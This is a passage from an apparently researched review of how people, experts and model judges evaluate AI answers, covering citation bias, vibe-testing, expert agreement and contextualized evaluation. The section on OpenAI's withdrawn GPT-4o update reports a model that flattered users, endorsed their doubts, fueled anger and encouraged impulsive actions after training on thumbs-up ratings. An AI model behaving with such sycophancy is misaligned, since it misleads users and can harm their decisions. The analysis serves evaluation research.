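A one-standard-deviation advantage in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's estimated chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. Because the regression holds variety constant, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again, so the researchers who voted may have disliked repetition rather than well-referenced answers. Unique content had a slightly larger association with winning (4.2 points), and length had no significant association.

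A smaller collection of 169 comparisons, judged by annotators with PhD-level training, showed the same pattern for the variety and number of citations. The annotators also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Voters in both collections could open the cited sources, but the votes don't show how often they did. As with formatting, varied citations may have attracted votes themselves or may have come with better-researched answers.

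Hou and colleagues then gave the same answers to four model judges. All four favored varied citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points on the SciArena data, even though they couldn't open the sources. Their preferences differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalized a higher count by 12.8 points, while two others showed no significant preference.

### Where people and model judges differ

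Hou and colleagues chose in advance which features to study. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) instead uses a program to find features that distinguish the answers in a pair. It starts with 27,734 pairs from three collections of human votes, including Arena's, and leaves out questions with an objectively correct answer, which makes its data more relevant to underspecified questions than most.

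They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set of 32. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature based on its most extreme examples. Another model tested the descriptions on new pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed.

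GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. All three favored answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned toward answers that were flexible and accepted uncertainty. This suggests that model judges may undervalue answers that leave room for different circumstances, although this contrast between answers covers much more than missing context. People were also more likely than the models to favor answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy.

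Wedgwood and colleagues ran a similar analysis on comments from two Reddit forums, one about academic life and one about legal problems. On the academic forum, people favored shorter, less formal comments, while GPT-5.1 favored longer, more formal ones. These were comments by people rather than AI answers, and Reddit votes can depend on when a comment appeared and who saw it.

The result is also doubtful because the labels for the winning and losing comments may have been swapped. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The model and the users may really have preferred opposite comments, but swapped labels would turn 70% agreement into 30%. In the analysis, users of the legal forum appear to have rated automatic bot replies highly, which would be surprising. Swapped labels would reverse the academic-forum result, so someone should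 check them before relying on it.

### How users test models for themselves

Many people also compare models informally, using questions from their own work. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about this practice, often called vibe-testing, and analyzed 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs, Reddit and YouTube. Of the survey respondents, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had found that a model felt different from what its test scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well an answer fitted their workflow. Almost all respondents were technical users, so these figures may not apply to the general public.

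Someone who tests a model this way knows the context and can often try out the answer, for example by running the code. But the result may not help anyone else, because other people would ask different questions and value different things.

Itzhak and colleagues then tried to automate the process for programming problems. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a model rewrite each problem to suit each user. An answer won if it was the only one that worked. Otherwise, model judges chose between the answers from the user's point of view. The judges always had the user's description, but the answering models got information about the user only from the rewritten problems.

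For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons with GPT-4o on the original problems and 94% on the rewritten ones. When the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the user, it won 8%, so new wording alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.1 often gave short answers focused on the solution, which might not suit a beginner unless the question made clear who was asking.

This suggests that context can change which model is better for someone, but the evidence comes mostly from model judges. Six graduate students who checked a small sample largely agreed with the judges on the original problems. Agreement on the rewritten problems was low, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive. Rewriting also changed the problems' length and requested style, so the missing context may not explain the whole effect.

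### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In deployed products, companies can use people's ratings to change the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

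Part of the cause seems to have been a reward that OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users. In such trials, it looks at ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It had no test specifically for flattery at that stage.

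These users knew their own situations, but they judged answers before living with the consequences. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy being told that the plan is brave, rate the answer highly, and then, months later, regret quitting.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. The update also altered how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose flattering answers only about half the time. But even a small average preference could matter, because training repeatedly reinforces answers that earn a higher reward.

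## Comparisons of experts with non-experts

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, while the users in its trial liked it. This could be a reason to let experts choose between answers. Experts may catch errors that other people miss, rely less on surface cues, or recognize when two answers are equally good. But they can't tell from their training who is asking the question. Studies use "expert" for anyone from a graduate in any subject to a licensed therapist, so their results are hard to combine.

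### Catching planted errors

In an early comparison, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) counted 20 people as experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. These people were probably skilled readers, but not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the questions. The other judges were 377 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

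Wu and Aji selected 40 questions whose answers the general public should be able to judge. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each, some with factual errors or bad English, at about 50 or 100 words. One flawed answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into ratings on the scale public comparison sites typically use.

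| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

These ratings imply that crowd workers would choose the correct 100-word answer over the one with major errors 59% of the time, experts 83% and GPT-4 97%. Crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while experts rated the short correct one higher. Neither group clearly distinguished a correct answer from one with a single minor error, such as a made-up name.

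Wu and Aji conclude from the lengths of the chosen answers that the experts were the least biased toward long ones. But on average, the experts rated 100-word versions 154 points above their 50-word counterparts, compared with 93 points for the crowd workers and 316 for GPT-4. The crowd workers' choices were closer to random, which shrinks every gap in their ratings, so it is unclear whether they or the experts cared more about length.

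The experts declared more ties than the other judges, and they agreed little with any of them. Kappa was 0.08 between experts and crowd workers, 0.09 between experts and GPT-4, and 0.14 between experts and Claude-1. However, the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Each version appeared in about 33 of their comparisons, so a difference of a few dozen points could be due to chance.

In a further test, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowd workers rated the short correct answers and the short answers with major errors as almost equally accurate (963 and 955), while experts rated the correct ones much higher (1040 and 787). So the crowd workers either couldn't tell which answers were accurate or didn't check. Giving accuracy less weight than other qualities can't alone explain their ratings.

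Other non-experts have done better with more help. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, screened crowd workers in several rounds and gave them ten web pages for each question. The workers spent 13 to 14 minutes on each task. In predicting the workers' overall ratings, their ratings of factual accuracy had almost three times the weight of their ratings of whether an answer had the right amount of information. The workers also agreed well with one another, scoring 0.74 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

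People who liked an answer may also have rated it as more accurate, and the study had no experts for comparison. Even so, it suggests that non-experts sometimes do badly because they lack time and sources as well as training.

### The reasons people give

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts across seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field and experience of work such as teaching it. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In some pairs, people had written both answers, and in others, GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, had written one. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

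Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers were more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, which cited it equally often.

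One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. An expert preferred the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both left out genetics. A reader who didn't know about the genetic cause would have had trouble noticing the omission.

However, the experts and the crowd workers judged answers to different questions, from different models. The crowd workers didn't have to explain their choices, and their comments were about a third as long as the experts', which left less room to mention accuracy.

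An answer that satisfies an expert may also be harder for other people to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople tended to trust answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. The panels were very small, so a larger study might not find the same contrast between the two models.

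### What lay raters miss in emotional support

There is often no single correct reply to someone who describes a painful situation. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or looking for advice. The model wrote three answers to each post, one in its default style, one as a friend and one as a therapist.

The researchers distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe the post's writer, reframe the situation by suggesting another way to see it, or endorse the writer's view of what happened and who was to blame. The experts were two clinically trained raters from a university's counseling program. The lay raters were 94 adults in the United States, who each read one post and its three replies.

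| Behavior | Reliability of a single lay rater | Sensitivity of lay majority | Specificity of lay majority | Agreement between trained raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Sensitivity is the share of behaviors marked by both trained raters that most lay raters also noticed. Specificity is the share of behaviors considered absent by both trained raters that most lay raters also marked as absent. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or chance.

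At a reliability of 0.08 per rating, researchers would need to average about 46 lay ratings to reach 0.8, a common standard. Even then, the average would be misleading if most people overlooked the same kinds of endorsement.

Lay raters found the three styles about equally helpful, with averages from 2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more and reframed it less than the therapist-style replies did. Ranking the styles by perceived helpfulness would not have shown this difference.

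The evidence that lay raters miss endorsement is limited. The 60% figure is based on 18 of 30 cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement themselves. They also didn't rate how helpful the replies were, so the study doesn't show that they would have chosen different replies from the lay raters.

Whether endorsement is a mistake depends on context that a post may omit. Agreeing could be kind and accurate if a colleague really did treat the writer unfairly, but it could make the conflict worse if the writer misread the colleague. A trained rater may be better at noticing that a reply takes sides, but has read only the writer's account and can't independently check whether the writer is right. The lay raters couldn't check this either, because they were judging replies to other people's posts.

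### Therapists who preferred the model's answers

Experts and non-experts sometimes make the same choice. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 150 users and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from a public mental health forum. For each question, they saw one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, without being told who wrote which. They rated the answers one at a time for qualities such as clarity and respect.

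Therapists and the general public both rated the models' answers higher on every quality. The therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. So at least in this setting, professional training didn't reverse the general public's preference.

The result is less certain for therapists than for users. Wang and colleagues ran 18 tests on the therapists' ratings, and only three passed their strict threshold for multiple tests. Eight would have passed with the usual correction for 18 tests. The models' answers were also much longer than the therapists', so length may have influenced both groups' ratings. A short public post also may not represent what a therapist would tell a patient they knew.

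About three-quarters of the users said they would still rather get help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model to patients, even for general mental health information. These preferences are compatible with the ratings, because the participants rated only the text of an answer, and a therapist can also ask questions, remember the patient and take responsibility for the advice.

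### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

Experts may also choose an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote them, and also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy. The table, calculated from the published rates, covers about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores.

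| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These rates may be somewhat too high, since clinicians could have adjusted their scores to fit their choices. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46% of comparisons, and conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. But in most of those cases the clinicians had scored the two answers as equally safe, so it was reasonable to choose on other grounds.

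The researchers also report that length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (0.588 against 0.551, where 1 is a perfect fit). Calling completeness a surface feature seems wrong, because an answer about chest pain that omits a warning sign could hurt someone.

A more convincing reason for caution is that a comparison doesn't show when both answers are bad, so a model can win often and still give many unsafe answers. GPT-OSS-120B, the clinicians' favorite, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. The models had answered different sets of questions, so this gap doesn't show that either was safer.

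### Why experts disagree

Experts should tend to reach the same verdict when a question has a checkable answer. When a question is underspecified, they may agree on the facts but imagine different people asking it. For example, if asked whether coffee is good for you, a cardiologist might think of a patient with hypertension, while a sports nutritionist might think of an athlete before a race.

Experts can also agree on the context but weigh an answer's qualities differently. Xu and colleagues explained the disagreements among their experts this way. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They had only one legal expert, so their study can't show whether lawyers would agree with one another. That expert preferred GPT-3's answer to a human answer in nine of ten comparisons.

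In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 cases where the choice depended on values. Pairs of physicians made the same choice in 38% to 82% of the cases, depending on the pair, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.24. They chose clinical actions rather than AI answers, but their disagreement suggests that medical training doesn't determine how to weigh competing goals.

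*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides more direct evidence about missing context. It analyzes part of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations used to test AI, in which 186 physicians judged whether individual replies met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed about a reply were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. For example, if physicians disagreed on 15% of replies when there was no uncertainty, they would disagree on about 31% when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, the odds were almost the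 same as when there was none (1.01 times).

That contrast fits the idea that experts fill in missing details differently. However, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician judged, so they could have missed an effect.

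#### Near and deep expertise

Being an expert in a field doesn't make someone an expert on every question in it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having five experts judge long reports on computer science questions, written by AI systems that search the research literature. Four of the experts had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four specialized in computer science and one in mathematics.

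Two experts who compared the same reports gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time, counting it as a disagreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. Their figure would be consistent with full credit. If that is what they used, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons, and most of their disagreements were over whether either report was better.

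The researchers then varied how well the experts knew the topic. In the "near-expert" condition, four of the experts each judged reports on five existing questions close to their specialty. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts wrote their own questions about topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research.

Afterward, the experts reviewed passages where a model judge had disagreed with them about relevance. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or accept the model's as a matter of opinion. In both conditions, they kept their own verdict about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's verdict more often, while deep experts more often accepted it as a matter of opinion.

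The deep experts had also written the questions, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of knowing why a question was asked. They may have been more willing to call a passage optional because they knew what they wanted to learn. Another interpretation is that people defer to a model when they are less sure of the subject.

Hwang and colleagues also found that the model judge's overall scores matched near-experts' preferences more often than deep experts' (65.0% of 60 comparisons against 57.3% of 75). They suggest that model judges can imitate a general researcher but not a specialist. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be due to chance.

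### Should experts always decide?

The case for relying on experts is strongest when an answer contains an error that the asker can't recognize. If an answer about coffee gives a dangerous caffeine limit for pregnant women, the asker's preference for that answer isn't evidence that the limit is right. Experts can also notice what an answer leaves out, as in the question about baldness.

When both answers are accurate, the asker has the advantage of knowing their own situation. Suppose that when one answer has a serious error, an expert picks the sound one 90% of the time and an asker 60%. Suppose also that when both are accurate, the asker picks the one that suits them better 85% of the time and the expert, who has to guess who is asking, 60%. If 10% of pairs contain a serious error, the asker chooses well in 82.5% of all pairs and the expert in 63%.

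With these invented numbers, experts would make more good choices than non-experts only if over 45% of pairs contained a serious error. But if choosing an erroneous answer did five times as much harm as choosing an unsuitable one, experts would be the better evaluators once more than about 14% of pairs contained such an error. The right evaluator therefore depends on how common and how harmful errors are, as well as on who is better at spotting them.

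Experts could also remove erroneous answers first and leave askers to choose between the rest. If the experts removed every answer they recognized as erroneous and rejected no sound ones, this would lead to a good choice in at least 85.5% of pairs in the first example. A company could, for instance, have specialists check the facts in two answers about coffee, then let coffee drinkers choose between them.

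This arrangement would still fail when askers don't know the relevant facts about themselves, like the coffee drinker with undiagnosed high blood pressure. A doctor can't tell from the question that this person has the condition, but knows to ask about it.

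## Trials that give evaluators the missing context

Researchers can supply the missing context by inventing details about the person asking. For example, they might tell evaluators that a person asking about coffee has hypertension, then see which answer the evaluators pick and whether they agree with each other more than they do without that context.

### How contextualized evaluation works

Malaviya and colleagues call this procedure contextualized evaluation. They present the context as a short interview. For example, an assistant asks whether the user has hypertension, and the user says yes.

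To write the interviews, the researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro read each query and judge whether context would help. If so, the model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a list of possible answers. One query asked for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, and its questions covered the budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), the traveler's favorite activities and who else was going. The researchers kept the 1,881 queries for which all three models judged that context would help, and randomly chose one model's questions for each. They then dropped any question that one of the models judged unimportant.

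The models kept an average of 9.32 questions per query. No query started with more than ten, so they removed fewer than one per query on average. The 251 people from Prolific who checked the questions for 154 of the queries were stricter, and majorities considered only about 76% of the questions important. They judged about 90% of the lists of answers realistic and 80% diverse, but only 75% complete.

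Finally, GPT-4o picked a set of answers, one per question, that described a single, consistent asker. Evaluators who received this context first marked whether each of the two AI answers met each item in it. With nine items, that meant 18 checks. They then chose an answer or declared a tie, and explained why.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three conditions. With no context, the models and the evaluators saw only the query. With evaluator-only context, the evaluators also knew who was asking, but the models did not. With context for both, the models and the evaluators knew who was asking.

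The models in each pair were next to each other in Chatbot Arena's 2024 ranking. For each pair and condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 verdicts. The researchers chose the condition at random each time, and nobody judged more than three examples.

### How much agreement improved

| Models compared | No context | Evaluator-only context | Context for both |
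|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67% | 75.00% | 76.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99% | 71.33% | 74.67% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33% | 74.00% | 74.33% |

The agreement rate rose in all six cases. In a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Malaviya and colleagues wrote that context significantly improves agreement among both people and model judges. For people, however, only one of the six gains was statistically significant on its own, an 8.68-point rise for Claude and Llama with context for both.

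The three comparisons are more convincing together. Giving context only to the evaluators raised agreement by an average of 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 if we treat all 300 pairs of answers as independent. So the improvement is probably real, but it is small. People who voted at random and declared a tie 10% of the time would reach 69% agreement, and the evaluators who had the context were only 2 to 6 points above that.

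The published percentages also allow us to work out how the panels of three voted:

| Verdicts on 300 pairs of answers | No context | Evaluator-only context | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agreed | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differed | 53 | 32 | 32 |

Even when everyone on the panel knew who was asking, they were unanimous on less than a third of the unchanged answers. Giving context only to the evaluators raised kappa from about 0.05 to 0.15 if 10% of verdicts were ties, or from about 0.17 to 0.26 if people used all three options equally. Different guesses about the asker therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement in this experiment.

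One reason may be that the two answers often suited the invented asker equally well. Malaviya and colleagues looked separately at pairs where one answer met more of the context than the other. When only the evaluators saw the context, agreement on those pairs was between 79% and 82%, and the researchers report gains of 9 to 15 points over having no context.

Those gains are wrong, or at least mislabeled. The baseline figures in that table (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%) are supposed to come from people, but they match the model judges' figures elsewhere in the paper exactly. The version published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025 has the same row. With the actual human figures as the baseline, the gains would be about 11 to 13 points.

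Correcting the row still leaves the comparison unfair, because the baseline covers all the pairs, while the figures with context cover only those where one answer had a visible advantage. Evaluators might have agreed more about those pairs anyway. A fair baseline would use the same pairs, judged without context.

### The reasons evaluators gave

Context also changed how people explained their choices, reducing the share of explanations based on surface features by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o classified the explanations, treating clarity, conciseness, style, formatting, tone and length as surface features, and relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail and fit with the context as content.

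Some of this fall would happen even if context had no effect on how people chose. Evaluators without context couldn't give fit with the context as a reason, while those with context had just checked about nine items for each answer, which gave them an obvious reason to write down. People also don't always know what influenced them. In Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments, few participants mentioned simplicity, although it affected their choices.

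A better test would randomly add a list or padding to one of the answers and count how many votes the addition gained or lost with and without context. If context makes people rely less on surface cues, the addition should have less effect when they have context.

### Whether context changed the winner

Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which of two models wins. The table lists each model's win rate in the order the models are named. The remaining verdicts were ties.

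| Models and evaluators | No context | Evaluator-only context | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini, people | 40.24 – 48.78 | 40.86 – 50.54 | 52.75 – 32.97 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini, model judges | 39.07 – 53.00 | 53.69 – 46.04 | 68.05 – 31.79 |
| Claude – Llama, people | 58.75 – 37.50 | 45.88 – 36.47 | 55.55 – 24.44 |
| Claude – Llama, model judges | 47.36 – 47.07 | 44.86 – 54.57 | 75.29 – 24.49 |
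| Gemma – Jamba, people | 38.82 – 54.12 | 36.67 – 50.00 | 49.43 – 34.48 |
| Gemma – Jamba, model judges | 55.16 – 39.16 | 46.65 – 52.91 | 63.89 – 35.93 |

No ranking changed when people had the context while judging the same kind of default answers. GPT-4o lost to Gemini by 8.5 points when the judges had no context and by 9.7 points when they did. The human rankings reversed for two of the three pairs of models only when the models had the context too.

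In that condition, the evaluators were reading different answers. If both models are told that the asker has hypertension, both can write about blood pressure, and the evaluator judges which did it better. A model that guesses poorly about askers might still be very good at following instructions about them. The reversals therefore show that models can rank differently on these two skills, but not that uninformed evaluators had picked the wrong default answers.

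The reversals also involve few verdicts. GPT-4o went from 33 wins and 40 losses to 48 wins and 30 losses, and Gemma went from 33 wins and 46 losses to 43 wins and 30 losses. Each change is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain either one but is less likely to explain both.

When given context, model judges reversed the rankings of default answers in all three comparisons. One reversal means little because Claude's lead without context was only 0.29 points. The judges' instructions also changed. Without context, they only had to say which answer was better, whereas with context they had to check each item of context and choose the answer that met more of them. Ties fell from 5–8% of verdicts to less than 1%, probably because one answer nearly always met more items than the other.

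Among people, by contrast, ties rose from 7% of majority verdicts to 13% over the three comparisons. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, while ties rose from 4% to 18%. Perhaps some evaluators had preferred Claude's answers for reasons that stopped mattering once they knew what the asker wanted. If so, context helped by removing weak preferences rather than reversing strong ones.

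A stable win rate can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If context moved ten verdicts from GPT-4o to Gemini and ten others from Gemini to GPT-4o, the totals would stay the same. This could easily happen when the invented askers vary from one query to the next. Malaviya and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could count the changed verdicts, though they would need to allow for noise because different people judged each condition.

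A more serious problem is that evaluators who were given context were always given a checklist too. People who have to check two answers item by item will read them more closely, whether or not the items describe the asker. To separate the effect of context from that of the checklist, researchers would need one group that reads about the asker without filling in a checklist, and another that checks general qualities, such as accuracy, without knowing who is asking.

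### Contexts that reverse a preference

Pitis and colleagues built a collection of questions for which context should decide the better answer. Each question comes with two good answers and two contexts, and one answer is better in the first context while the other is better in the second. In one example, someone wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The other covers sales and supply chains, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

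GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the answers and contexts. The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer, repeatedly asked the model to reject weak examples, and ended with 11,167 pairs of contexts. Each context came in two forms. One states a criterion, such as whether the answer considers the economic impact. The other describes a situation from which the evaluator has to work out the criterion.

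| Who chose | Given a criterion | Given a situation |
|---|---|---|
| People (100 examples of each) | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |

The percentages show how often judges chose the intended answer. A judge who ignores the context will choose the same answer both times and so be right exactly half the time.

People almost always chose the intended answer, so agreement was much higher than in the trial by Malaviya and colleagues. But Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the examples easy, to avoid any with a doubtful answer. For instance, the criterion about economic impact nearly repeats the topic of one of the essays. The result shows that context can decide between two good answers, but not how often it does so for ordinary questions, because the researchers threw out the examples in which it didn't.

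The gap between people and models was widest when they had to infer a criterion from a situation. Models also sometimes ignored context completely. Pitis and colleagues told a small version of Llama 3 that they were looking for bad examples and that poor answers should get high ratings, but it still picked the answer labeled as better in 86.5% of cases from one dataset. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may do better. Anyone who gives context to a model judge should still check that its verdicts change when the context does.

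### When people agree about the situation but not the answers

Real situations don't always point to a single answer. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* with AI assistants that remember their users' tastes. Each example changes only the situation and keeps the user's taste, the request and four possible replies the same.

A user who likes food so spicy that it numbs the mouth asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. The assistant should recommend something very hot if the user is eating alone, but set the preference aside if the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the sauce.

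Two annotators independently judged 400 such situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time (kappa 0.985) on whether the user's preference should guide the answer. They also marked every reply they would accept, but their sets matched exactly only 62.0% of the time.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because matching on a set means matching on all four replies. The annotators agreed on 87.72% of individual replies, with a kappa of 0.728. If disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four about 59% of the time (0.8772⁴), which is close to the actual rate. Still, they found it easier to agree on what the situation required than on which replies met the requirement. One reply to the noodle question, for example, is a medium-heat hot pot with the chili oil on the side, which some people would consider a fair compromise and others would think too hot for the companion.

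Written contexts were also easy to get wrong in this sample. The researchers had revised situations in 107 of the 200 pairs before the annotators began. In 16 of those revised pairs, and in none of the others, both annotators reversed the original labels, judging that the preference applied only in the situation where it was labeled as not applying. In 20 of the 400 situations, both annotators rejected all four replies.

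Lu and colleagues then had eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, write their own replies to the unrevised examples. Depending on the model, both replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. The usual mistake was to follow the user's taste in both situations. A model scored the pairs, and no person checked its verdicts on these replies.

At least one of the failures is debatable. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn at a market. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to a better café later. The judge decided this didn't fit the situation, but some coffee enthusiasts would be happy with it. People can have the full context and still disagree about whether an answer is good.

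### Whose situation the evaluator gets

An invented context describes only one of many possible askers. The three questions about the trip to Switzerland have three, four and four possible answers, which makes 48 kinds of traveler. An evaluator who reads a description of one traveler can tell which itinerary suits that person, but learns little about which would suit the other 47. Most queries had about nine questions, and so many more possible askers.

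The choice of askers also affects the win rate. Suppose that 20% of the people who ask about coffee have a health condition, but the program that invents contexts gives the condition to half of its askers. If evaluators always pick the answer that suits the asker, the answer about blood pressure will win 50% of the comparisons instead of 20%. Adding more evaluators wouldn't correct this. Researchers can correct it because, unlike with ordinary votes, they know which context each evaluator saw. They can report the results for each kind of asker separately and then weight them by how common those askers really are.

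A test by Pitis and colleagues suggests how far invented contexts are from real ones. They took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and had GPT-4 guess a context from each question and its two answers. Adding the guessed contexts improved nine models' accuracy at predicting the real votes by between 1 and 8 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from 72.0% to 77.1%. When GPT-4 was also told which answer had won, its contexts raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy to 85.8%.

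The last figure is too high to be a fair target because a context written to explain a vote can reveal that vote. But contexts guessed without seeing the vote brought only modest gains, which suggests that a plausible asker often differs from the actual one, or that people vote for reasons that have little to do with their situation.

A person's earlier choices may be a better source of context. Pitis and colleagues created five imaginary users and had GPT-4 infer a profile of each from a sample of their choices. Without a profile, a model trained to predict choices correctly predicted 52.8% of the users' other choices. With a profile based on 32 choices, it predicted 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the user's true profile. GPT-4 had also made the imaginary users' choices, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

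The most reliable method is to ask people, when they write a question, what they want and why. This costs more and raises privacy concerns, especially for medical questions.

### Whom the default answers suit

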